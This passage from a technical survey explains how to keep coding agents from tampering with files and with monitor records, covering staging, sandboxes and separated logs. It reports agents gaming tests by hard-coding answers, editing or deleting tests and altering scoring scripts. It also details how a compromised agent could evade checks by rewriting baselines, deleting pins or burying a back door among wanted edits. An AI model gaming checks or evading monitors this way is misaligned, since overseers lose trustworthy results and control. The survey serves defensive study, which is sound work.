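| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS and Codex tied for the fewest prompts, and none of YoloFS's prompts concerned files inside the project. A test program answered every prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so the figures measure how often the setups interrupt someone but not whether that person makes good decisions. They also don't measure how prompts accumulate in a long session, where one saved rule could cover many later accesses.

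YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB file at within about 2% of the speed of ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it. Zhong and colleagues also recreated a developer's work on the Linux kernel, including builds and a series of edits. YoloFS took about as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. In a separate test, OverlayFS could not go past about 50 snapshots because its list of layers exceeded a kernel limit.

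### If the agent is compromised

The eight corrections came from an agent that was trying to do what the user asked. They are useful evidence about mistakes (case 1) and about hostile programs that an honest agent runs (case 3), at least if the damage is easy to notice. They are very weak evidence about an agent that follows injected instructions or has its own aims (case 2), because such an agent can read the same list of changes and leave the harmful one in place.

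Staging doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Commands run with YoloFS as their entire filesystem, and the kernel identifies programs on the agent's side and blocks them from committing changes, altering access rules or answering permission prompts. The same limits apply to a malicious build script that the agent runs.

This protection covers only programs that run inside the staged view. YoloFS uses the harness's hooks to send each command there. Zhao writes that Aegis OS users must turn off the harness's built-in file and shell tools or route their calls through the sandbox. Otherwise, an edit could go straight to the real files.

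A compromised agent's best remaining option is to get the user to accept the change. It can place a back door among hundreds of edits the user wanted and describe them all as a refactoring. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Wu and colleagues cite this figure as a reason for automated review. It suggests that users rarely refuse, but it doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

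Fewer prompts can also mean less review. In 50 scripted sessions, Zhao counted 860 prompts when the user had to approve each change, and 50 when the user approved only each session's final commit. When one approval allowed all commits for an hour, there was only one prompt, so 49 of the 50 commits reached the real files without anyone reviewing them first.

Aegis OS makes an exception for files that other programs run, such as git hooks, `Makefile` and `package.json`. It prompts the user about changes to these files even during the hour, and did so in all ten of Zhao's tests. But a back door in `auth.ts` would pass without a prompt. This kind of permission is reasonable for an experimental branch that someone will review later, but it defeats the purpose of staging for a project that goes straight into use.

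The user should also stop the agent's background processes before the final review. A program still running could change a staged file after the user reads it but before the commit, which is another check-to-use gap.

### When the user edits the same files

Suppose the agent's layer contains a new version of `config.py`, and the user meanwhile corrects a different line in the original. A simple commit copies the agent's version over the file and erases the correction. The agent's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because its programs read only the version in the layer.

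BranchFS prevents this by making the originals read-only while any layer exists. If several agents are working in parallel, BranchFS accepts the first commit and invalidates the other layers. This design suits competing attempts at one bug, but it would frustrate a developer who wants to keep working during an hour-long session.

Aegis OS lets both sides continue and compares three versions when the agent commits: the saved starting version, the user's current file and the agent's staged file. For a line that originally set a timeout to 30 seconds, the outcomes are:

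| Starting version | User's file | Agent's file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | Conflict, and Aegis OS refuses the whole commit |

Refusing the whole commit matters because the agent's other changes may depend on the conflicting one. In ten trials with two agents changing the same line, Aegis OS detected every conflict and left the real files untouched.

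Edits to different lines can also clash. In another ten trials, one agent renamed a function while a second added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The line-by-line comparison found no conflict, but the merged program wouldn't compile. Aegis OS caught all ten cases by running the compiler on the merged copy before the commit. These were small tests that Zhao designed for the system, and a compiler can't detect a clash if the merged program compiles but behaves wrongly. The user should therefore review the merged result, which neither side has tested.

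A commit that spans files and databases could also fail after updating one but before updating the other. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) first stages the changes in every store, then makes them all visible with a single update to a central record, so other programs read either the old state or the complete new one. In a test that explored many alternatives, Chronos ran 16.7 times as fast as copying a PostgreSQL database for each one.

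### Why network effects are different

An overlay works because the filesystem controls both the write and the later read. It can store a new `auth.ts` and return that version when the agent opens the file. The filesystem doesn't control remote services. If an agent creates an issue on GitHub, its next step may need the issue's number, which only GitHub can assign. The staging system can send, refuse or delay the request, but it can't produce GitHub's response itself.

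Delaying an action works when the agent doesn't need an answer to it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until a check of the whole task has passed. In one example, an agent reads logs containing an access key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they could leak the key. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the test before any harmful effect became final, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those checks themselves, so the comparison may not reflect how well the actual products would do. Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it.

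*AtomicFaaS* (2026), a proposal for programs that run on cloud platforms, sorts outside actions into three classes:

| Class | Example | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible | A payment | Send a second request that cancels or refunds it |
| Deferrable | A confirmation email | Hold it until the work succeeds |
| Uncompensatable | Any other action, such as posting a password publicly | Record it |

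Even a reversible action, such as a payment, takes effect when it is performed instead of being staged like a file change. The refund is a new event that may come too late or fail. AtomicFaaS records each call before sending it, so a crash can't leave an effect without a record.

Wu and colleagues' results show that file rollback helps little with leaks. In 682 shell tasks that included leaks and network misuse, 21.2% ended in harm with their recreated YoloFS commands, about the same as the 19.7% without any approval system. They attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent. Their version left out YoloFS's access rules, which might have stopped some programs from reading the credentials.

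Caper turns off outside network access while it tests a command and reports each attempted connection to the reviewer. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved sources such as package registries, because the downloaded files stay in the isolated copy and disappear if Caper restores it. Staging changes on a remote service would need support from the service. Chronos can stage database changes only because every query to the tables it manages passes through its own software. A user can set this up for a local database but rarely for somebody else's.

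## Keeping the monitor and its records out of the agent's reach

Staging protects the real files only because the agent can't accept its own changes. Baselines, pins, approvals and snapshots need a similar barrier, but they are often stored on the agent's machine under the agent's account.

### Three conditions from 1972

The US Air Force faced an early version of this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away from the machine, which doesn't help against a malicious user who has an account and can run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do. A compromised agent is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user.

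Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter the checker can make it approve anything.
- Every access must go through it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security system and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

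Systems of the time failed this test. On a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working for a user. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson added that a failed attempt to break in would still leave the system's security unknown.

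Many agent tools don't check every access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls because they also cover the programs that a tool call starts, which the harness can't control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes another gap. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so an injected prompt or a careless approval can lead to a command running unsandboxed.

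The checks must also be active before any project code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that a project's code could run before the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays loading project settings until the user consents.

Few systems fully meet the size requirement, since the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. Anthropic's alternative is to rely on components that have withstood years of attacks. The standard virtual machines and system-call filters in its products held up, while the weak point in a reported data leak was a proxy that Anthropic had written itself. This is one company's experience, and widely used components have had serious flaws too. Good documentation at least lets outsiders judge a design, but Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough for people to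 know how far to trust them.

### What an attacker gains from each record

The monitor itself can be much smaller than a kernel, but its program and records all need protection:

| Item | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|
| The monitor's program | The monitor reports that nothing has changed |
| The monitor's settings | An added exclusion removes a file from the next check |
| Baselines | An altered file matches its recorded hash |
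| Pins | An altered program passes the check |
| Trust records | A new hook or script counts as already approved |
| Snapshots | A restore brings back the attacker's version, or fails because the copy is gone |
| Logs | The evidence of what happened disappears |

Deleting a record can help an attacker as much as rewriting it. If the attacker deletes a pin, a trust-on-first-use system will accept whatever program it finds next. The agent also shouldn't be able to read snapshots and logs, because they may contain passwords.

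Suppose the user and the agent share an account, and the user has saved the hashes of the project's git hooks in `~/git-baseline.txt`. A malicious build script changes a hook, then regenerates the baseline with the same `sha256sum` command the user ran, so the next check passes. This is case 4. A better hash function or comparison wouldn't help, because the script needs only the permissions that every program under that account already has.

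Some common precautions don't help much either. If the user makes the baseline read-only, the script can make it writable again, because it runs as the file's owner. Changing the owner to the administrator also fails if the file stays in the user's home directory. On Linux and macOS, deleting or renaming a file normally requires permission to write to its directory, not to the file, so the script can put a different file in its place.

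A digital signature reveals a rewritten baseline if the agent can't reach the private key. But the attacker can still delete the baseline or replace it with an older one that has a valid signature. The monitor should therefore fail closed when the baseline is missing, and get the latest version number from somewhere the agent can't write.

### Separate accounts and read-only mounts

The simplest barrier is a separate user account for the monitor. The agent runs as `agent`, while `monitor` owns the records in a directory such as `/var/lib/agent-monitor/`. The monitor can read the workspace, but `agent` has no access to the monitor's directory. The operating system applies these permissions to every program the agent starts.

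The separation fails if `agent` can become an administrator without a password. On Linux, membership in the `docker` group has almost the same effect, because Docker can start a container with access to the whole disk. The separation can also fail if the agent and the person have the same user number. NVIDIA warns that a process in an OpenShell sandbox gets every permission that mounted files grant to its user number. Many Linux desktops assign 1000 to the first user, and many container images assign it to their default user. An agent running under that number could therefore write to the person's files in any writable directory that the container shares with the host.

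A read-only mount lets the agent read a directory but not write to it. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes how NemoClaw uses these mounts to protect system directories such as `/var/lib/dpkg`, where Debian-based systems keep their records of installed packages. A read-only mount can also cover a single directory, such as `.git/hooks`, inside a writable workspace.

Anthropic's desktop product for general office work, Claude Cowork, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Blocking deletion is useful, but an agent can still overwrite files. Anthropic also recommends resolving symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed, since a link inside an approved folder can point outside it.

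### Landlock rules on Linux

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts, without administrator rights. A launcher lists the directories the agent may read or write, applies those rules to itself, and then starts the agent. *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for the feature (Salaün, 2026), states that a process can add restrictions later but can never remove existing ones.

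Four details matter when Landlock protects a monitor's records:

- Emptying a file is a separate right from writing to it. Landlock can restrict this only from the third version of its interface, which arrived in Linux 6.2. On an older kernel, an agent that can't write to a log under the Landlock rules may still be able to erase its contents.
- The rules don't apply to files that were already open, as Salaün notes. The launcher must close its own logs and databases before it starts the agent.
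- A rule that allows writing to a directory covers everything below it. The launcher can't allow the whole workspace and then make an exception for `.git/hooks`. It has to list the other directories separately or use a read-only mount for the hooks.
- A rule for one layer of an OverlayFS filesystem doesn't restrict the combined view. The launcher has to set rules for the paths that the agent will use.

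Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. This makes sense for a document viewer, where partial protection against the program's own bugs is better than none. It is riskier for an agent. Someone who leaves an agent unattended because it has a sandbox may be worse off if the sandbox is incomplete and nobody notices.

### How OpenShell builds its sandbox

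OpenShell uses several of these barriers together. As of November 2026, NVIDIA gives the following order for starting an agent on Linux:

1. The component that creates the container or virtual machine sets up the outer boundary and an account without administrator rights.
2. OpenShell's runtime inside the sandbox checks that it has no administrator powers, can't gain any, and has the kernel features it needs.
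3. The runtime validates its startup data and installs a first filter on system calls. It then creates a launcher whose child processes inherit limits on network use.
4. The supervisor, which is outside the sandbox, verifies the boundary and permits the launch.
5. The new process turns off core dumps, copies of a program's memory that the system may save after a crash.
6. The process applies a mandatory set of Landlock rules and then the user's own filesystem policy.
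7. The process installs the remaining system-call filters and starts the agent.

The agent's code doesn't run until step 7, when all the limits are in place. The filters block the system calls that the agent would need to undo a read-only mount or change another process's memory. Users can't turn these filters off.

By default, OpenShell makes `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc` and `/var/log` read-only. The agent can write to its working directory and `/tmp`, and it can't access any path the policy doesn't list. It therefore can't replace system programs or change which security certificates they trust. OpenShell also rejects a policy that makes the whole disk writable.

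#### Best-effort and required policies

The mandatory Landlock rules in step 6 hide OpenShell's startup files and its private channel to the supervisor. They require Linux 6.2 or an equivalent, and the sandbox won't start without them. The user's own policy has a separate setting, which defaults to `best_effort` but can be set to the stricter `hard_requirement`.

In May 2026, NVIDIA described a more permissive version in which `best_effort` applied to Landlock as a whole:

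| Problem | May 2026, `best_effort` | November 2026, `best_effort` | November 2026, `hard_requirement` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel doesn't support Landlock | Warns and starts without it | Refuses to start | Refuses to start |
| A path in the user's policy is unavailable | Skips the path and logs a warning | May skip the path, and reports a high-severity finding | Refuses to start |

Skipping a single path is usually harmless. Landlock denies access to anything that no rule allows, so the agent loses access to that path, which may stop a tool from working. It is more dangerous if OpenShell can't apply the user's policy at all. The mandatory rules still hide OpenShell's own files, but the agent may be able to use other files that the policy was supposed to protect.

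`hard_requirement` is the better choice if the safety of the records depends on the user's policy. Its drawback is that the sandbox won't start if any listed directory is missing from an image, but the user finds out before the agent starts work and can easily fix it.

#### Checking OpenShell against the three conditions

The kernel applies the file rules to every program in the sandbox. Docker and Podman give the agent's container no network connection except a private channel to the supervisor, so the agent can't get network access by ignoring the proxy settings. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, this protection depends on a network plug-in that enforces the rules.

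Moving the supervisor out of the sandbox made it harder to tamper with. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell fixes the filesystem and process limits when it creates the sandbox, so a hasty approval during a session can't loosen them. Network rules, however, can change while the agent is running, and an approved destination stays available until someone destroys the sandbox.

The size condition is harder to satisfy because OpenShell depends on the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a policy prover that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the operator's limits. The prover can reveal a policy that is too broad, but it doesn't verify the programs that enforce the policy.

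OpenShell's filesystem rules don't detect or reverse changes in the workspace, which stays writable, but they can protect another monitor's records if those records are outside the writable directories. Read-only exceptions inside the workspace may not work. If a policy makes `/sandbox` writable and lists `/sandbox/.git/hooks` as read-only, the hooks would probably still be writable under Landlock's rules. Trying to create a harmless file in that directory would show whether they are.

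### Configuration that the agent may never write

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for agents: limiting network access to known destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to agent configuration wherever it is stored. The operating system should enforce both write restrictions.

NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of sensitive paths outside the workspace, such as shell startup files, that the agent can't write to even if the user approves. The user may approve other writes outside the workspace case by case. But NVIDIA recommends blocking all agent writes to agent configuration files, including hooks, skills, MCP settings and instruction files, even with user approval. Users have to edit these files themselves.

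The ban is strict because hooks and MCP startup commands often run outside the sandbox, and a harmful hook committed to a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. Blocking writes outside the workspace also protects baselines, pins and snapshots stored elsewhere on the disk.

The rule also blocks harmless edits, such as those that Wu's agents made to `AGENTS.md`. An agent could instead write its suggestions to an ordinary file, and the user could copy the parts they want into `AGENTS.md`. The user might copy the text without reading it carefully, but copying takes more deliberate effort than clicking a button. The rule doesn't cover `Makefile` or `package.json`, so those files still need monitoring.

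A fixed boundary can make approvals less tiresome. Anthropic reports that adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox allows writes inside the workspace and denies network access by default, so the agent can do most of its work without asking.

### What a virtual machine adds

A container shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. An attacker who gains administrator rights inside a virtual machine may be able to disable the controls its kernel enforces, but not those the host enforces. Anthropic says that two of Claude Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine and would survive such an attack. The monitor's records should therefore be on the host or another machine.

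Claude Cowork mounts only the folder the user selects and the `.claude` folder, while login credentials stay in the host's password store. The agent's code may be able to write to the mounted folders, so neither is a safe place for a baseline.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. No program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept running code inside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

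Anthropic considers the reduction in security from this change minimal. That is convincing for hostile code (case 3), which the virtual machine still confines, but less certain for an agent that misuses the harness's own tools (case 2), because the program that handles the agent's requests now runs on the host. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, where they run like other installed software. A server with permission to write to the monitor's directory could change the records even though the agent's shell commands can't.

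These boundaries matter even if the model usually resists injected instructions. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, an employee was tricked into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so nothing about it looked like an injection. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the leak.

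### Sending logs to another machine

Isolation can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Companies often install security software on employees' computers, but Claude Cowork appears to that software as a single virtual machine process. As of May 2026, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

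The timing of the copy matters because an attacker may be able to alter log entries until they are copied elsewhere. If a server collects the log every ten minutes, a malicious program that takes control of the logging system at 10:07 could change everything recorded since the last collection at 10:00. If the logging system sent each entry to the server immediately, the program could not change the server's copies of entries from before 10:07. It could still send false entries from then on, or none at all, so the server should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

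According to NVIDIA, each sandbox in OpenShell's May 2026 design sent its logs to the gateway, the service that creates sandboxes and stores their policies. This separates the logs from the agent if the gateway runs on another machine. On a laptop, the logs and the agent are normally on the same disk.

An agent that can connect directly to the log server may be able to read or delete old entries as well as add new ones. After the data leak through its proxy, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there. A supervisor outside the sandbox should therefore send the entries, using credentials that allow only adding new ones.

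Using another agent to read the logs is risky, since the logs may contain the injected instructions. When Anthropic employees discussed the malicious prompt from the exercise on Slack, one pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### Arrangements for three common setups

The right arrangement depends on where the agent runs. The table gives a reasonable setup for a laptop, for a CI runner (a machine that builds and tests new code automatically), and for a hosted sandbox that another company operates:

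| | Laptop | CI runner | Hosted sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's program and settings | A system directory | The image for a separate checking job | The service that controls the sandbox |
| Baselines and pins | A directory owned by `monitor` | A protected branch and the checking job's image | The controlling service's storage |
| Trust records | A directory owned by `monitor` | Reviewed settings on a protected branch | The controlling service's database |
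| Snapshots | A directory owned by `monitor`, plus an external backup | Commits on the git server | Storage outside the sandbox |
| Logs | Another machine | The CI service or a log server | A separate log service |
| Who can write the records | `monitor` and the administrator | Project maintainers, and the CI service for logs | The controlling service and its operators |
| Cost in convenience | Shared file permissions, and a password for each baseline update | A second job for each run, and a new image for each tool update | Startup delays, and copying files in and out |

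On the laptop, the command that updates a baseline should require something the agent doesn't have, such as the administrator's password or a hardware key. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands as the user can approve its own changes. Product settings stored in the user's home directory can be exposed in the same way. In June 2026, NVIDIA documented that OpenShell's local gateway reads its settings from `~/.config/openshell/`, which also holds the certificates for controlling the gateway. A sandboxed agent can't normally access that directory, but an agent the same user runs without a sandbox can.

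On the CI runner, a check at the end of the agent's own job isn't enough, because hostile code from that job may still be running or may have altered the checking program. A second job on a fresh machine can compare the agent's proposed changes with the protected branch. The agent's job should have no permission to push to that branch.

A hosted sandbox provides the strongest separation of the three. Cloudflare runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the customer's code runs outside it, starting the sandbox and sending it work. But if that code checks the files by running `sha256sum` inside the sandbox, it relies on a program that the attacker may have replaced. It is safer to copy the files out, hash the copy, and use only that copy afterwards.

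The startup delay is now small. Cloudflare reports that version 1.0 of its software takes a median of less than 600 milliseconds from starting a prepared sandbox to running the first command, down from about four seconds. Keeping two copies of the project is the larger inconvenience. In one of OpenClaw's remote setups, users who change files on their own machine after the initial copy have to recreate the sandbox before the changes appear there. OpenClaw recommends this setup for long-running agents and CI, where people seldom edit the same files during the session.

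## Testing the controls and stating what they guarantee against a compromised agent

Keeping the records out of the agent's reach satisfies only one of the assumptions behind each control. The others concern what the records contain, which files they cover and what happens during the check itself. Written out in full, the guarantees are:

- Monitoring: if the baseline was clean, the file was in scope, and the monitor and its records were intact, the monitor will find any change in the file's contents that is present at the time of comparison.
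- Pinning: if the pin came from the genuine program, the pins are intact, the checker identifies the code that actually runs, and that code can't change between the check and its use, the checker will refuse an altered program.
- Rollback: if an intact snapshot holds a sound copy of the file from before the damage, and the restore finishes without errors, the old contents will return.
- Staging: if every write goes to the separate layer, only the user can commit, and the user rejects the harmful change, the real files will stay as they were.

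Each premise fails in its own way:

| Control | Premise that fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Clean baseline | An existing back door counts as normal, and removing it raises an alert |
| Monitoring | File in scope | The monitor reports nothing, however large the change |
| Monitoring | Intact monitor and records | "No changes" is worthless as evidence |
| Monitoring | Change still present | A file that changed and changed back matches |
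| Pinning | Genuine first version | The checker accepts the malicious program and refuses the real one |
| Pinning | Intact pins | After a deletion, the checker accepts whatever it finds next |
| Pinning | Right code identified | An approved interpreter runs an altered script |
| Pinning | No check-to-use gap | The replacement runs although the check passed |
| Rollback | Sound, intact copy | The restore fails or brings back the damage |
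| Rollback | Restore without errors | The project is a mixture of old and new files |
| Staging | Every write goes to the layer | A write outside it changes the real file at once |
| Staging | Only the user can commit | The agent accepts its own changes |
| Staging | User rejects the change | The harmful version replaces the original |

An integrity checker isn't worth the effort without a clean baseline, according to Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses*. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* suggests making a commit just before the agent runs. This gives a clean baseline for tracked files if someone has reviewed the earlier commits. Baselines can also be wrong without an attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a controller program that gave several agents the wrong starting revision. Recording each task's starting and final revisions makes such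 mistakes visible.

Detecting tampering often depends on keeping a key secret from the agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes a list of installed agent definitions with a keyed hash, which only someone with the key can compute. By default, any program running as the same user can read the key and forge a valid hash. The hash therefore detects merge errors and stray edits, but it can't guarantee that a compromised agent running under that account hasn't changed the list.

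Close resemblance to an approved version doesn't guarantee that an update is safe, though accepting similar versions would reduce the trouble that pins cause at every update. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this approach using a fingerprint that measures how similar two files are. A strict threshold blocked ordinary maintenance, while a loose one let harmful updates through. In two further checks of one file each, a small harmful variant passed and still gave the normal outputs that the researchers tested.

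Rollback can restore a file in the workspace but leave it altered under a second name elsewhere. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent can change a file outside the workspace by editing a hard link to it inside. nono 0.47.0 restores a file by renaming a fresh copy into place, so the name in the workspace would point to the restored contents, while the outside name would still point to the altered ones.

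Docker's clone mode is a good example of a precisely stated guarantee. Docker gives the virtual machine read-only access to the user's repository, and the agent works on a private clone. Even with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, the agent can't modify any tracked file or anything in `.git` on the user's machine. But Docker also states that the agent can still read the whole repository, including ignored files such as `.env`.

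### The controls in each of the four cases

The table applies these guarantees to an honest mistake (case 1), misuse of the harness's own tools (case 2), hostile code with the agent's permissions (case 3) and an attacker who can write to the control's records (case 4). It assumes the other premises hold.

| Control | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects: the damaged file no longer matches | Detects: the report lists the harmful edit among the wanted ones | Detects: the comparison covers changes by any program | No guarantee: the attacker can update the baseline |
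| Pinning | Prevents: the checker refuses a program that the agent overwrote | Prevents use of altered programs only: unaltered ones still pass | Prevents use of replaced programs only: hostile code can still run through an approved interpreter | No guarantee: the attacker can replace or delete the pin |
| Rollback | Allows recovery: an earlier copy exists | Allows recovery: an earlier copy exists, but someone has to notice the edit | Allows recovery: but only if the product also saves files that scripts change | No guarantee: the attacker can alter or delete the copies |
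| Staging | Prevents: the originals stay in place until the user commits | Prevents: but only if the user recognizes the harmful edit | Prevents: the script's writes also go to the layer | No guarantee: the attacker can change what the user is about to accept |

The entries for case 2 or case 3 replace those in the last column if the baseline and snapshots are also stored on another machine that the agent can't write to.

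In case 2, monitoring and staging both work only if a person can tell the harmful edit from the others. That is much harder than noticing a missing directory, the typical problem in case 1. None of the cells includes a guarantee against a program reading a file or sending its contents elsewhere.

### Harms that remain when every control works

#### A harmful edit that looks like the task

Suppose the user asks for a faster login function and the agent's version skips one permission check. The monitor correctly reports that the file changed, but the user expected a change, so the report doesn't help them find the missing check. University of Cambridge guidance on Docker sandboxes says that a sandbox doesn't replace reviewing the agent's changes before merging them.

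Passing tests don't replace review either if the agent wrote them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and checked the results with hidden tests. When the project contained a one-page file of coding rules, Codex CLI 0.163.0 reported success in 11 of 36 steps even though its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. It had followed a rule in the file that conflicted with the task, and its own tests passed because they reflected the same reading. The 11 steps came from only four projects, and none involved an attack.

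The measures against this harm are line-by-line review and tests that the agent cannot read or edit. A reviewer who knows what the login function must never do will find the missing check sooner than one who only confirms that the tests pass.

#### A permitted program used for a bad purpose

A program can match its pin and still do something the user never wanted. For example, Docker's local sandboxes by default forward the user's SSH agent, a helper program that holds the user's SSH keys and signs login requests. The private keys never enter the sandbox, but any process inside it can use the helper to sign data or log in with those keys.

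Network limits narrow what such a program can do, especially if they cover individual requests as well as destinations. Dhuri put a filter between the agents and a practice server to block requests that its rules forbade. Agents tried 11 forbidden requests across 5 of the 90 runs with the filter, and it blocked them all. In a group of 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the server in 7.

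Limiting only the destinations an agent can reach gives weaker protection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations misused a service they had permission to reach. Credentials with narrow rights help because the service then rejects the unwanted operation. The Cambridge guidance also recommends keeping the list of allowed domains in the repository, so that a colleague reviews each addition.

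#### Data that has already left

NVIDIA warns that an OpenShell agent can send workspace contents, credentials or conversation history to any host it can reach. A restore can't undo that, so the best protection is to keep secrets where the agent's programs can't read them. This rules out environment variables, which container-based process sandboxes don't isolate, according to NVIDIA's AI Workbench documentation.

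It is easy to leave a secret where an agent can read it. Dhuri's test system accidentally gave every agent the access keys of four AI providers. One agent printed all four when it listed its environment during a task, although no run used another provider's key. Docker's sandboxes reduce this risk by having a program outside the virtual machine add the key to approved requests. If a secret leaks anyway, the user has to revoke it.

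#### A file that a trusted program runs later

A git hook, build file or editor task runs without the sandbox's limits when a program outside the sandbox runs it. Docker's current list of such files also includes the settings files of Claude Code and Codex, which can define startup commands. Docker advises checking hooks separately with `ls -la .git/hooks/`.

Clone mode keeps an altered hook off the user's machine, but it only delays a harmful `Makefile`. If the user merges the agent's branch and runs `make`, the build commands run with the user's full permissions. Building and testing the merged project in another sandbox that holds no valuable credentials avoids this. Besides changing files, processes in Docker's local sandboxes can write text to the user's clipboard, so Docker recommends checking the clipboard before pasting after untrusted code has run.

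### How well edit checks catch altered tests

The best measurements of file-edit checks come from research on cheating in programming tests. An agent can get a passing result by fixing the program, changing the test, or writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Only changing the test modifies a file that the agent should have left alone.

#### Checks that look for edited test files

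*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. Each workspace contained the test script and most of the test cases, and the agents could edit both. The researchers looked for cheating by checking whether either test file had changed, running additional tests that the agents could not access, and asking language models to judge the solutions. They then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

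| Result in 154 runs per agent | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Modified the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted the test script | 0 | 0 | 5 |

These counts follow from the published percentages, although one passage gives six deletions instead of five. By the table's figures, the edit check raised six alerts in 462 runs. Only one was for something the researchers counted as cheating, and the solution in that run was still correct. In the runs with deletions, Gemini had apparently tidied up after passing the tests. The check missed all 13 runs with hard-coded answers because those agents had changed only the solution file.

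A model that read the solutions did much better. GPT-5 judged the Codex and Claude Code runs, missing two of the 12 that involved cheating (about 17%) and wrongly flagging about 1% of the others. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the solutions were short programs for contest problems, which are easier to judge than changes to a large project.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that how much cheating an edit check would catch depends on the model. As in the experiment by Bobadilla and colleagues, the tests contradicted the task, so passing them required cheating. In one set of tasks based on real software projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of cases, so editing tests accounted for at most 58% of their cheating. An edit check would have missed the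 rest.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Models that read the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating in small problems, but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects. All of these agents and judges are more than a year old, so the differences between methods of checking are more useful than the rates for particular models.

#### Replacing the scorer instead of watching it

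Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, studied agents that train machine-learning models and then run a script to score the result. The script was in the workspace, so an agent could raise its score by editing it. It could also train on the held-out test data. The researchers ran scripted attacks of both kinds on three tasks, with 120 runs for each level of protection and each of two small language models:

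| Protection | Attacks on the scorer that succeeded | Attacks on the test data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hash check, with scoring by an original copy | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The hash check only recorded that the script had changed. Using the original copy to calculate the score protected the score from any changes the agent made to its own version. Neither control helped against the agent reading the test data, because reading didn't change any file.

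Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary request to improve the score. These agents edited the scoring script or its output in half of the runs. None of the edits affected the result when an original copy of the script did the scoring. The researchers counted every such edit as an attempt at tampering, so the 50% figure doesn't show that the agents meant to cheat.

In 120 control runs under each condition, the detectors raised no false alarms. But this was an easy test because the control agent never changed any files. The agents in Dhuri's study edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because their tasks required it, so an alert for every edited test file would have fired in 88% of the steps. The original copy also made the median run with an ordinary request about 25% to 31% longer.

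#### When to check, and what isolation leaves open

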